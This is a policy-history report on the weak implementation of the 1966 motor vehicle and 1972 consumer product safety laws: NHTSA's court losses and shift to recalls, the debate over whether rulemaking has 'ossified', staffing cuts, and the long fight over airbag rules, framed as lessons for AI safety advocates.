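# Weak Implementation of US Auto and Consumer Product Safety Laws, and What It Implies for AI Safety Advocates

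## What the 1966 and 1972 safety laws promised, and what had to happen next

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 and the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 are the main US federal laws on the safety of cars and of household goods. Consumer advocates campaigned for both laws, which each gave an agency the power to write binding rules on how products must perform. The agencies then issued rules slowly, lost some of the important ones in court, and often deferred to the companies they were supposed to regulate. This record is now relevant to people who campaign for laws on advanced AI, because they have recently begun to get laws passed.

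A statute affects what companies do only once it is implemented, which requires rules, budgets, staff, inspection, enforcement and defence in court.

### What Congress ordered

The National Safety Council estimated that car crashes killed 49,000 Americans in 1965. That November, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. The carmakers blamed the deaths on drivers and bad roads. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, President Lyndon Johnson's administration sent Congress a bill that would have let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to issue safety standards, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff attacked it for that. The Senate committee added fixed deadlines for the standards. The bill then passed the Senate 76 to 0 and the House 371 to 0.

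The final text used the word "shall", so the Secretary had to issue a first set of standards by January 31, 1967, based on existing standards, and new and revised ones a year later. A new agency inside the Commerce Department would do the work. It later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and this report uses the later name for both.

Every standard had to serve "motor vehicle safety", and it also had to be "practicable" and "objective". Congress defined only "motor vehicle safety", which meant protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in accidents that still happen. The other two terms have roughly their ordinary meanings. A standard is practicable if manufacturers can meet it, and objective if a laboratory can tell a pass from a fail without relying on anyone's opinion. The agency, and ultimately judges,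 had to decide what would count as proof of either.

In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 history of NHTSA, Mashaw and Harfst read larger ambitions in the law. In their account, Congress expected the agency to force technology, by compelling safety features that manufacturers would not pursue on their own. Congress also expected the protection to reach everyone, whatever they could afford, and ranked cost below safety. Johnson went further and promised that every new car from the 1968 models on would be "as safe as modern knowledge knows how to build it", according to the LBJ Presidential Library's text of the *Remarks at the Signing* (1966). The Act contains no such promise. It defines a safety standard as a "minimum standard" aimed at unreasonable risk, so NHTSA's record looks worse measured against the speech than against the statute.

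*Regulation by the numbers* (Kelman, 1974) explains that until 1972, few household goods had federal safety rules, and those rules came from separate laws on flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys. The Consumer Product Safety Act covered nearly all the rest and put them under a new Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Its five commissioners would serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In his *Statement by the President on His Decision To Sign 37 Bills* (1972), Richard Nixon called the act the most significant consumer protection law of that Congress.

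A CPSC standard had to be "reasonably necessary" to prevent or reduce an "unreasonable risk of injury". The wording was similar to that of the 1966 law, but Congress also required the commissioners to make several findings first: how serious the risk was, how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needed those products, how the rule would affect their usefulness, price and availability, and whether some other means would disrupt business less. The agency now had to prove its case on cost as well, which had ranked second in 1966.

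The 1972 law also changed the verb, saying that the CPSC "may" issue standards, and nothing in its sections on standards required any particular one. As a partial substitute, anyone could petition for a rule and expect an answer within 120 days. If the commissioners refused, a court could order them to begin a proceeding but not to finish it. This right to go to court covered only petitions filed more than three years after enactment.

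Both Acts also preempted state standards. Once a federal standard took effect, a state could not keep a different one for the same aspect of a car's performance or the same risk from a household product, though the CPSC could grant exemptions for stricter state rules. A weak federal standard can therefore do some harm, because it displaces stricter requirements that a state might have set.

### From the signature to a changed product

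The agencies first needed money. The laws authorized up to $11 million for NHTSA's vehicle work in fiscal 1967, rising to $23 million in 1969, and up to $55 million for the CPSC in its first year. But an agency can spend only what Congress later appropriates, which can be far less. *Landslide Nixon*, a newspaper column Nader wrote in early 1973, gives the example of a 1972 law meant to reduce repair bills from flimsy bumpers. The administration budgeted $7 million for it, less than a fifth of what Congress had authorized. Congress seems to have foreseen some of this for the CPSC, since it required the commissioners to send their budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. Nixon specifically objected to the budget language in the Consumer Product Safety Act when he signed it.

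The agency then needed people and facts. Johnson nominated William Haddon, a physician who had published widely on accidents, to run NHTSA, and admitted in the same speech that nobody knew for certain whether faulty brakes caused more crashes than soft road shoulders or drunk drivers. To write a rule on brakes, the agency needed crash data, test vehicles, and a repeatable test procedure. The first deadline fell less than five months after the signing, which is presumably why Congress told the agency to start from existing standards.

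In the rulemaking that follows, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules through this notice-and-comment procedure (Garvey, 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*). The Administrative Procedure Act is the general law on rulemaking.

For the CPSC, Congress added several steps. The commissioners had to begin with a notice inviting outsiders to submit an existing standard or offer to write a new one. They had to accept at least one competent offer unless they chose to propose an existing standard. While the outsider worked, normally for up to 150 days from the notice, the CPSC could not publish a rival proposal. It usually could not draft one either, though it could if the only accepted offer came from a company that made or sold the product. The CPSC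 had 210 days from the first notice to propose a rule or drop the matter, then 60 days to issue the final version, which had to take effect within another 180. These periods added up to 450 days, or about fifteen months, but the commissioners could extend any of them if they published a good reason.

Under either Act, an affected company then had 60 days to challenge a new standard in a federal appeals court. Judges in the late 1960s and 1970s, faced with new agencies that could write rules for whole industries, developed what lawyers call hard look review. The U.S. Supreme Court gave it its best-known form in 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which arose from the long dispute over airbags. The review is narrow in that a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, but the court does ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained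 its decision, with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" (opinion quoted in Pierce, *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, 2026). An agency also loses if it relied on improper considerations or overlooked an important aspect of the problem, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review* (2026), which introduces a current debate among scholars over whether to reconsider the doctrine.

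So an agency can be right about the danger and the remedy and still lose in court because it answered an objection badly. The same duty applies when an agency wants to abolish a standard, as in *State Farm*, where the court reviewed the revocation of a rule. The CPSC faced a stricter test, because a court could uphold its standards only if "substantial evidence on the record taken as a whole" supported the commissioners' findings. Mashaw and Harfst point out that judges review a standard before any company has tried to comply with it, so the agency has no experience under the rule to show them.

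A standard that survives still needs lead time for factories to retool, normally 180 days to a year for cars and 30 to 180 days for other products. The last step is enforcement, which relies on manufacturers to certify their own products, since neither Act generally required government approval before sale. The agency inspects and tests products and can penalize violations. In 1966 the penalty was up to $1,000 per vehicle, with a ceiling of $400,000 for a related series of violations. A company that sold 100,000 noncompliant cars in one such series would therefore owe at most $4 per car. The government could also ask a court to halt sales, which would have been a greater threat to a carmaker.

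### Standards and recalls

The standards discussed so far apply only to products made after they take effect. Recalls cover products that people already own. Once an agency or a company identifies a safety defect in a particular model, the company must do something about the units it has sold.

The 1966 Act required manufacturers to tell buyers by certified mail what a defect was, how dangerous it was and what repair it needed, but did not make them pay for the repair. It was stricter about cars still on the dealer's lot, which the manufacturer had to buy back or fix at its own expense. Owners got free repairs only through amendments in 1974, which a White House memorandum at the Ford Presidential Library summarizes for the president. The 1972 Act was stronger from the start because it let the CPSC order a company to repair the product, replace it or refund the buyer, though the company could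 choose which. However, the commission must hold a formal hearing before issuing such an order, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) reports that it will usually try to negotiate a voluntary remedy before seeking one.

Congress gave NHTSA its recall power "almost as an afterthought", as Mashaw and Harfst put it, because people already understood that broken equipment caused very few crashes. Congress wanted a new kind of crash protection in every car on the market, and recalls, which can fix defects such as a cracked wheel, are a poor way to achieve that. NHTSA nonetheless came to issue many recalls and few new standards.

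### What counts as weak implementation

Implementation is weak when an agency has the legal power to make a change that the statute calls for, but the change comes very late, much reduced, or not at all because one of the stages above failed. Three other situations can look like weak implementation to an outsider.

In a hypothetical case, Congress orders the CPSC to ensure within two years that portable heaters shut off when they tip over. Six years later, fires started by tipped heaters have fallen by much less than half. Has implementation been weak?

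The order may have been weaker than it sounded, requiring only a warning label, which every heater now carries. In that case the agency did its job and the fault lies in the statute, as it did with the 1966 recall letter. Or Congress may have changed its mind in the third year and withdrawn the order, which would be repeal. Something like it happened in 1974, when many drivers complained to Congress about the ignition interlock, a device that kept a car from starting until they buckled up, and Congress banned it. One may think the ban cost lives, but elected legislators made that choice openly.

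The third possibility is the easiest to misread. Suppose the CPSC issued a good rule on time and every heater sold since then complies. If heaters last ten years and households replace a tenth of them each year, then four years after the rule took effect 60 percent of the heaters in use still have no switch. The rule is working about as fast as it can. Cars also stay in use for years, so the death toll soon after a standard takes effect says little about whether the standard was any good. (In 1966 Congress tried to get around this by ordering standards for used cars as well.)

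Suppose instead that the CPSC had money for two engineers, proposed a rule in the fourth year, and a court struck it down in the sixth because the agency had not responded to a manufacturer's cost figures. That is weak implementation, because the agency had the power to act and an order to do so, but the heaters did not change.

If the CPSC issued its rule on time but required only a switch that nine in ten heaters already had, the rule would still meet the definition of weak implementation because it would barely change conduct, even though the agency could truthfully report that it had met its deadline. Cases where the statute itself is the obstacle are harder. Congress chose to require the findings and outside drafters in the 1972 law, so one could fairly call them defects of the law rather than of its implementation. It seems more useful to ask first whether the agency had enough power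 to act, and only then who made that power so hard to use. Calling implementation "weak" also doesn't settle who is to blame. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) blames the legal environment rather than industry pressure, and their later article describes NHTSA's staff as resourceful survivors.

### What both sides knew at the signing

None of this would have surprised Nader. The *New York Times* asked him for a statement the day before the September 1966 ceremony, and he handed it out at the White House. In a column for Common Dreams (2016), he quoted it as saying that turning potential into reality would take "competent and vigorous administration of the laws", along with new priorities in the factories. In *NHTSA's Past and Potential* (2006), he recalls that the statement also urged every concerned group to keep a continual watch on the new agency. This is his own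 paraphrase, written four decades later, but it is consistent with the passage he quoted.

After losing the fight over the bill, the carmakers said they supported it, provided the government was "reasonable" about the standards. Time (1966) reported that before the bills became law, the industry had named Thomas Mann, a former Under Secretary of State and a good friend of Johnson's, as president of its trade association at about $100,000 a year. His job was to work closely with Haddon and speak for the industry while the agency wrote its rules.

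According to a 1969 Time profile of Nader, lobbyists' favorite tactic against the new consumer laws was to persuade Congress to provide only token funds to administer them. The food industry had fought the Fair Packaging and Labeling Act, which passed in the same year as the auto safety law, and lost. Three years later, the Food and Drug Administration had funds for only two employees to enforce it.

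## Why NHTSA came to issue fewer safety standards and more recalls

By 1976, at the end of its first decade, NHTSA had about 50 safety standards in place, covering brakes, windshields, seat belts, fuel tanks and nearly everything else on a car. The pace then slowed. Mashaw and Harfst quote a 2004 study in which the agency acknowledged that between 1974 and 1986 "no major new FMVSS [federal motor vehicle safety standard] went into effect." Meanwhile, recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

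Mashaw and Harfst think NHTSA shifted from safety standards to recalls because American law treats the two very differently. Judges and politicians distrust standards, which set requirements for a whole industry before any harm occurs. A recall resembles an ordinary lawsuit over defective goods, since it makes one company fix a product that has already failed. In their account, courts, Congress and several presidents each made standards harder to issue or recalls easier, and NHTSA moved its effort to recalls, where it met less resistance.

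Legal scholars have since made NHTSA their favorite example of "ossification", the thesis that procedure, analysis and court review have made rulemaking too slow and burdensome for agencies to use. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, argues that the data don't support this thesis. Whether the thesis is right matters to anyone drafting a safety law, because limiting court review would do little for an agency whose main problem is that it can't pay for engineers.

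### Six losses in ten cases

Courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, and the agency lost six, three of them in 1972. The losses included the two most ambitious standards NHTSA had tried to set. In 1972, *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* sent back most of the standard on passive restraints (airbags and other protection that works without the occupant doing anything) because of how the agency had specified its crash-test dummies. In 1978, another court threw out a stopping-distance standard that would have pushed truck makers to adopt antilock brakes.

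The courts wanted "real world" evidence that the equipment a standard required was practicable. But NHTSA was supposed to force carmakers to develop and adopt new technology, and there was little such evidence for equipment that few cars had. The easiest standards to defend in court were therefore those that required what carmakers already did.

The timing was also bad because NHTSA was about to move to broader standards, the kind for which it had the least road experience to show a judge. Most of its early standards described particular parts and took a lot of staff time to defend and update. The broader ones would limit, say, the force on an occupant's head in a crash and leave the engineering to the manufacturer.

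Carmakers also had a reason to fight small rules. Clarence Ditlow, who ran an advocacy group, the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress in 2013 that an industry executive had once said that if companies tie regulators up in enough little things, "they never get to the big ones". This account is secondhand and comes from an opponent of the industry, but the tactic makes sense because even a company that loses such a fight uses up the time of the agency's few lawyers and engineers.

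### Why recalls were easier

In the mid-1970s NHTSA also went to court over recalls, and won several important cases. It relied on the per se theory of defects, under which the government only had to show that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. It did not have to show why the part failed, or that any failure had led to a crash. Failures caused by owners' misuse, such as overloading a vehicle, could also count if the manufacturer should have foreseen the misuse. Judges accepted versions of this argument in cases about wheels, carburetors, seat backs and windshield wipers.

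Recalls are easier for courts to judge than safety standards, because a recall case concerns broken parts that can be counted, while a case about a standard depends on a prediction. In an earlier article that Coglianese quotes, Mashaw and Harfst wrote that judges allowed recalls on evidence that "would have been laughed out of court" if offered in support of a standard.

In 1974, Congress also pushed NHTSA away from standards and toward recalls. After drivers objected strongly to the ignition interlock, Congress banned the device and gave itself a veto over future standards of that kind, a power that later turned out to be unconstitutional. The same act made recalls much stronger by requiring free repairs, doubling penalties, making companies report more, and letting NHTSA issue subpoenas and inspect plants.

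### Cost-benefit review, and who ran the agency

Presidents made standards harder to issue, but not recalls. From the mid-1970s, White House staff asked for increasingly strict comparisons of a rule's costs and benefits. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' spending and rules for the president, later took over this job. Nobody inside or outside the agency asked for such comparisons for recalls.

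Ronald Reagan made the demand much stricter in February 1981 with Executive Order 12,291. It required agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of major rules, to send the analysis to OMB before publishing, and to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. The order applied "to the extent permitted by law", and Reagan's officials cited that phrase when members of Congress accused them of overriding statutes. But the 1966 Act had ranked cost below safety, and NHTSA could not easily keep to that ranking when it had to get its rules past OMB.

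It is uncertain how much OMB review delayed rules. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found barely any meaningful association between OMB review and how long a rule took. But a study of how long rules take provides little evidence about rules that an agency never proposed because it expected OMB to object. The administration also held its own cancellations to a lower standard than new rules. When NHTSA suspended or withdrew rules at the administration's urging, it rarely provided the analysis that the order required for new ones, and the Supreme Court found the most important of these repeals arbitrary in *State Farm*.

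Well before Reagan took office, these outside pressures had gradually shifted power inside NHTSA from safety engineers to lawyers and cost-benefit analysts. The head of the rulemaking office, an enthusiast for forcing technology, ended up at a remote research facility in East Liberty, Ohio, and a "policy planner" took over the office. By 1978 new internal procedures had put lawyers and policy analysts in charge of rulemaking and required repeated checks, meant to protect the agency whenever a court, the White House or Congress reviewed its work. The checks probably did protect the agency, but they also slowed every rule, including the ones nobody would have challenged.

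### The 1980s

Reagan had campaigned on relief for the carmakers, who were losing sales and jobs on an unprecedented scale. NHTSA was an odd target, since it had put no significant new standard into effect since 1974. But in the administration's first sixteen months, by Ditlow's count, the agency rescinded, relaxed or abandoned rules in 21 instances and proposed to do so in 19 more.

Raymond Peck, a coal industry lobbyist, ran NHTSA from 1981 to 1983. Diane Steed, a former OMB analyst, succeeded him and served longer than any other administrator up to 2017. They rarely rejected staff proposals outright, and instead sent them back for more research. Mashaw and Harfst retell one engineer's story from the political scientist Marissa Golden's interviews with career staff about these years. The agency was considering a rule on child-resistant hooks in the rear seats of cars, at an estimated cost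 of one dollar per car. Peck kept returning the proposal and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents, which would save $300,000 a year on ten million new cars. The engineer was sure that Peck opposed the rule but did not want to go on record against it.

The career staff offered little resistance. Golden found that they still remembered the court defeats and the interlock, and cared more about avoiding another embarrassment than about issuing many rules. They also had reason to worry about their jobs. Repeated layoffs, and the threat of more, drove out nearly a third of the professional staff, including many of the mid-level engineers the agency needed to write standards. The operating budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988. If those figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real cut was about half, because consumer prices rose by roughly 60 percent over that period.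 The research staff benefited, because appointees who were not planning new rules let them study whatever interested them.

Congress could have ordered NHTSA to issue particular standards, and in the nine years before 1991 the Senate approved three bills that would have done so, all without opposition. All three died in the House. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1981 until Republicans took over the House in 1995. Ford had its headquarters in his district, and his wife was a lobbyist for General Motors. Dingell strongly supported regulation on most subjects. He had written the Endangered Species Act, and he opened hearings in 1981 by attacking Reagan's regulatory program for getting around the law. But he sided with the industry on cars, and as committee chairman he could usually stop a bill by keeping it from reaching the House floor.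 When James Scheuer, a Democrat on the same committee, spoke up for the airbag, he lost his subcommittee chairmanship in what was officially a reorganization.

### Why inaction was legally safe

Courts also gave little help to advocates who wanted more rules. They can review the repeal of a standard, as in *State Farm*, but an agency that is still studying a proposal has not yet made a decision for them to review. A judge who ordered the agency to hurry would be setting its priorities, which US courts mostly regard as a job for the elected branches. Courts will step in if a statute sets a deadline, but the deadlines in the 1966 Act covered only the first standards. Mashaw judged in 2003 that NHTSA had done no better than chance in the appeals courts: "Unless it does not do anything. Then it always wins."

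In *Public Citizen v. Steed* (1984), a court rejected NHTSA's suspension of an existing requirement to grade tires by how fast their tread wore down. NHTSA had argued that the grading procedure wasn't good enough. The court replied that no procedure could meet the standard the agency was now using, and compared its reasoning to a manual for "the compulsive perfectionist". Steed, who headed NHTSA, was at least as much of a perfectionist about new standards, but the agency had made no final decision on those that anyone could challenge.

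The same legal rule explains why Joan Claybrook left so few lasting standards. Claybrook, a protégée of Ralph Nader, had worked on the 1966 law as a congressional staffer and ran NHTSA under Jimmy Carter. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the agency ever had an administrator more committed to the law's original aims. She started many rules, but the agency's internal procedures were by then so slow that even a determined administrator could hardly finish one within a presidential term. The duty to justify a repeal covers only final rules, so her successors could withdraw her proposals or leave them unfinished.

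One of her unfinished rules was meant to protect pedestrians. Saylor's *The Road to Transportation Justice* traces it to 1975 research for NHTSA that identified a vehicle's height and mass as major causes of pedestrian injury. The agency published a proposal for softer bumpers on January 22, 1981, two days after Reagan took office. Ten years later it formally abandoned the proposal, explaining that passenger cars had become lower and lighter and so less dangerous to pedestrians. The notice did not mention pickups and SUVs, which were taller and heavier and quickly gaining market share.

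Saylor doesn't attribute this to Reagan. The plan for a pedestrian standard survived the first round of cancellations, and Claybrook had already prioritized airbags and side-impact protection over some of the pedestrian work. NHTSA had also proposed a third brake light two weeks earlier, on January 8, and Reagan's appointees finalized that rule in 1983, at an estimated cost to the industry of $40 million to $70 million a year. The change of administration let new officials choose which unfinished rules to complete, without having to defend the choice in court.

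### What the counts show

Coglianese agrees that NHTSA's output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in 1977–1986, but he disputes that the courts were responsible.

NHTSA issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before its court defeats of 1972, which suggests that the defeats did not paralyze it. Rules already well advanced in 1972 might explain that output, so Coglianese also looked at new proposals. These dipped in 1973, rose above their 1972 level in 1974, and fell steeply only after Congress banned the interlock that October. In 1976 a House committee attributed NHTSA's delays to the complexity of the issues, weak public support, industry resistance, demands for economic analysis and political interference, and its report did not mention the courts.

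Coglianese also thinks the risk of losing in court was small. He found 23 decided challenges between 1967 and 2013, involving about 2 percent of auto safety rules. NHTSA won 14 of these cases, and after most of its losses it could fix and reissue the rule. It won four of the first ten cases, which Mashaw and Harfst also count, and ten of the next thirteen.

Mashaw and Harfst reply that by the time NHTSA was winning in court, it was asking for so little that manufacturers had no reason to sue. They find only seven challenges to its rules in the thirty years after 1985, none from a major carmaker or the carmakers' trade association. The 2 percent figure is also weak because it gives a minor correction to a lighting rule the same weight as the airbag standard, which carmakers were far more likely to challenge in court.

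What the rules required is therefore a better test than how many there were. Coglianese's cost figures don't suggest a retreat, since federal standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001, both in 2002 dollars. But Mashaw and Harfst use the same NHTSA study to show that two requirements account for nearly all of the increase after 1974. The standards in force cost about $310 per car for 1974 models and $839 for 2001 models. Airbags account for $397 of the increase and a new side-impact test for another $129, which leaves a net $3 or so per car for everything else NHTSA required of passenger cars over those 27 years. Cost is only a rough measure of ambition, since a cheap rule can still be a good one. Even so, the $3 figure suggests that the agency was no longer forcing technology on the industry, apart from the airbag, which it had been pursuing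 since 1969.

It is not settled why NHTSA came to issue fewer standards. Coglianese suggests that any new safety agency will write most of its rules early. Some of NHTSA's first standards, including the one for windshield washers, adopted what the Society of Automotive Engineers already recommended, and once nearly every part of a car had a standard, there were few parts left to cover. He also points to fading public support after the seat belt interlock and to the agency's budget for operations and research, which declined from 1972 on. The courts did not set that budget, and the number of rules followed it fairly closely, with a lag.

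Coglianese is more convincing on recalls, at least for the 1970s. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, so the totals exaggerate how much NHTSA was doing. According to figures in Mashaw and Harfst's later article, NHTSA influenced 19 percent of recalls in 1966–1970, 61 percent in 1971–1975 and 57 percent in 1976–1980. Multiplying these shares by the number of vehicles recalled in each period gives very roughly 3 million, 20 million and 22 million vehicles in recalls that NHTSA influenced. Most of the increase came before the court victories of 1975 to 1977, and there was little further growth in the years right after them. Recalls for safety defects did rise over the longer term, from an average of 6.6 million vehicles a year through 1985 to about 15 million a year over the next three decades, a rise about twice as steep as the rise in registered vehicles.

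Mashaw and Harfst blame Congress and presidents as well as the courts for NHTSA's shift from standards to recalls. Their explanation holds up better than the popular one, in which a single court decision in 1972 frightened NHTSA out of making rules. The popular explanation fits these dates badly, and it leaves out Congress, which banned the interlock and passed the shrinking budgets. But a theory that covers all three branches of government is hard to refute, because almost any setback in Washington would count in its favor.

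### Has rulemaking ossified anywhere else?

If court review and analysis slow rulemaking in general, as the ossification thesis holds, other agencies should have slowed too. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed from 1950 to 1990. They chose Interior because its main bureaus, unlike NHTSA, existed throughout that period, so they could compare the years before 1976 with the years after. Under the thesis, the department should have proposed fewer rules in the later years, abandoned more of them and taken longer over the rest. It typically proposed 40 to 70 rules a year around 1960, well over 100 a year in 1976–1978, and 136 in 1988. It finished most of its rules within a year of proposing them and the vast majority within two. Yackee and Yackee allow that auto safety may be a real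 case of ossification, but they warn against judging everyday rulemaking by its best-known failures.

In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) answered that they had studied the wrong rules. He argued that ossification affects only controversial rules with a lot at stake, that the whole government issues about a hundred of these a year, and that we can't learn anything about them from an average over everything Interior did. He also objected that they started timing the rules too late. An agency does much of its work before it publishes a proposal, because courts expect the proposal to be close to final. Wendy Wagner and colleagues found that 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution took an average of about four years' work before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce also thought 1976 was the wrong dividing line, since judges were already making rulemaking difficult in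 the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Supreme Court removed some of the obstacles in 1973 and 1978.

Pierce's point about high-stakes rules is strong, though it is partly a concession, since he admits that he and others had often stated the thesis too broadly. His use of the EPA figures is less convincing. He applies the ratio from those figures to Interior's rules and concludes that most of Interior's rules actually took six to eight years. But the rules on toxic air pollution were probably among the harder ones, and he had argued that most rules are not like that.

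Pierce's historical comparison is even weaker. In 1852 Congress created a board to regulate steamboat boilers, with almost no required procedure and no court review. Within five years the board had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80 percent. NHTSA spent almost twenty years on a single well-known hazard. But these are only two cases, more than a century apart, and much besides the role of courts had changed in that time.

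His suggestion to judge agencies by the deadlines Congress gives them is stronger. One study found that the EPA had met only 17 percent of 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act. This shows that rules come later than Congress wants, but not whether courts, budgets or unrealistic deadlines are to blame.

Nobody has yet collected the data that would show whether courts make major rules slow. Pierce acknowledges that existing studies each cover only one or a few major rules, and he calls for a large sample that times each rule from the first staff work and counts the staff hours. That sample could establish only that major rules are slow. To show that courts are the cause, a researcher would have to compare similar rules that faced different risks of a lawsuit, or find agencies whose exposure to the courts changed while their budgets stayed the same. For NHTSA, a researcher could sort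 the rules by how far each went beyond what carmakers were already doing, then check whether the agency issued demanding rules again in years when money and political support returned. If it didn't, the courts, or the staff's memory of them, would be the likelier cause.

More recent work has not filled this gap. Yackee and Yackee's *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found evidence that those agencies issue many rules. That is evidence against a general paralysis of rulemaking, but Pierce could answer that the survey still doesn't isolate the high-stakes rules.

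### NHTSA's staff and rules up to 2026

Rulemaking at NHTSA did revive after about 2002. Congress had ordered many of the new rules, and most of them required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install.

NHTSA's size has risen and fallen with administrations, much as it did in the 1980s. It grew by 30 percent under Joe Biden and had about 800 employees at the start of 2025, according to *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says* (Shepardson, 2025). The agency laid off 4 percent of its staff in February 2025, then lost many more employees who accepted the Trump administration's financial incentives to leave. *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (Insurance Journal, 2025), a Reuters report based on data the government gave to Congress, put the loss at more than 25 percent, which would leave the agency with fewer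 than 600 people. The Transportation Department as a whole was losing about 7 percent of its staff. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the department had not cut any safety-critical employees.

NHTSA's funding has been shrinking too. Claims Journal's *US Auto Safety Agency Shedding More Than 25% Of Employees* (2025) reports that consumer groups asked lawmakers to reject a cut of more than $10 million to the agency's operations and research account, which they said would harm rulemaking and enforcement. The administration requested 6.8 percent less for NHTSA overall in fiscal 2026, and Congress then appropriated $23 million less than that request, according to *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog on Mandated Safety Rules*, an advocacy group's summary that draws on a Congressional Research Service report. The backlog began before these cuts. By 2022, NHTSA had finished six of the 22 rules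 that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015.

NHTSA is still active. *Driving Into 2026*, an overview for manufacturers by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports several major rule proposals since January 2025 and more than 30 investigations opened or upgraded. A proposal can loosen or tighten a standard, so the number of proposals is little evidence of how strict NHTSA intends to be. An NHTSA organizational chart that was online in March 2026 showed vacancies for the associate administrator for rulemaking and the lawyer in charge of vehicle safety standards, while the post of lawyer in charge of litigation and enforcement was filled.

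## The passive-restraint standard from 1969 to 1998

The airbag was the big exception to NHTSA's retreat from forcing technology, but the full mandate took almost thirty years. In July 1969 the agency announced that it wanted airbags in new cars by January 1, 1972. They were not required in every new car until September 1997, or in every new light truck until September 1998.

NHTSA pursued the airbag by amending a single rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. By 1983 it had published about 60 notices on the subject, according to Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The original 1967 standard required only seat belts, which most people didn't wear. In the early 1970s about 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts, and only 1 to 5 percent used lap and shoulder belts together.

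Passive restraints were meant to protect car occupants without requiring them to do anything. In an airbag system, a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and triggers the release of gas into a bag, which inflates, catches the occupant and deflates in less than half a second. An automatic belt is attached to the door and moves into place across the occupant as the door closes.

The delay each decision caused is how far it pushed back the date from which every new car had to protect its front-seat occupants passively. In July 1969, NHTSA's target date was January 1, 1972.

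### The first postponements

NHTSA made the early postponements itself, after hearing from carmakers and more than a hundred other commenters. Its formal proposal in May 1970 moved the date to January 1973. The final rule that November moved it to July 1973, and a reissued version in March 1971 moved it to August 15, 1973, when factories would be changing over to new models. Together, these changes added about nineteen months, which seems reasonable for a device still in development.

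In February 1972 NHTSA added two more years, making the date August 15, 1975. In the meantime, carmakers could choose to install seat belts with an ignition interlock. The carmakers had asked for this. Judge John Peck (1973), in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, records that NHTSA adopted the interlock at the request of Ford and other manufacturers, as an alternative to "the premature adoption of passive restraints". (He was a different man from Raymond Peck, who later ran NHTSA.)

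The White House may also have played a part in this. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, covers these years partly under the heading "A Presidential Intervention and Another Delay". Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that supported airbag rules, and he does not claim to be neutral.

### The crash-test dummy

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. General Motors did not join them. It had announced in 1970 that all its 1975 cars would have passive protection as standard equipment.

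The carmakers argued first that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. Peck (1972) rejected this argument in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*. In 1966 the carmakers' association had asked Congress to tie safety standards to the industry's pace of innovation, and a House committee had refused. NHTSA could therefore make companies spend more on safety technology than they otherwise would, as long as it didn't demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business.

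The carmakers' argument about seat belts was more serious. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents had found that nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles an hour. Belts also worked better than airbags in rollovers and in crashes with several impacts. The carmakers concluded that the government should get people to use the belts they already had, through interlocks or compulsory-use laws.

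But forecasts put belt use at no more than 60 percent even with such measures. Airbags also spread the force of a crash over more of the body and protected people who didn't fit well in belts, such as pregnant women. The court thought neither device was clearly better and left the choice to NHTSA.

The carmakers also complained that they had to meet a fixed date while NHTSA kept rewriting the rule, which by then had gone through 24 notices. The court had little sympathy, since the carmakers had requested most of the changes, which usually relaxed the requirements or gave them more time.

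NHTSA lost the case because it had specified the test dummy too loosely. The 1966 Act required standards to be "objective", and under Standard 208 a car passed if instruments inside a dummy recorded low enough forces in a test crash. NHTSA had borrowed the dummy's specifications from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own subcommittee described them as a guide for a research tool. The specifications allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and they were too vague about the chest and skull. The same car could therefore pass the carmaker's test and fail the government's.

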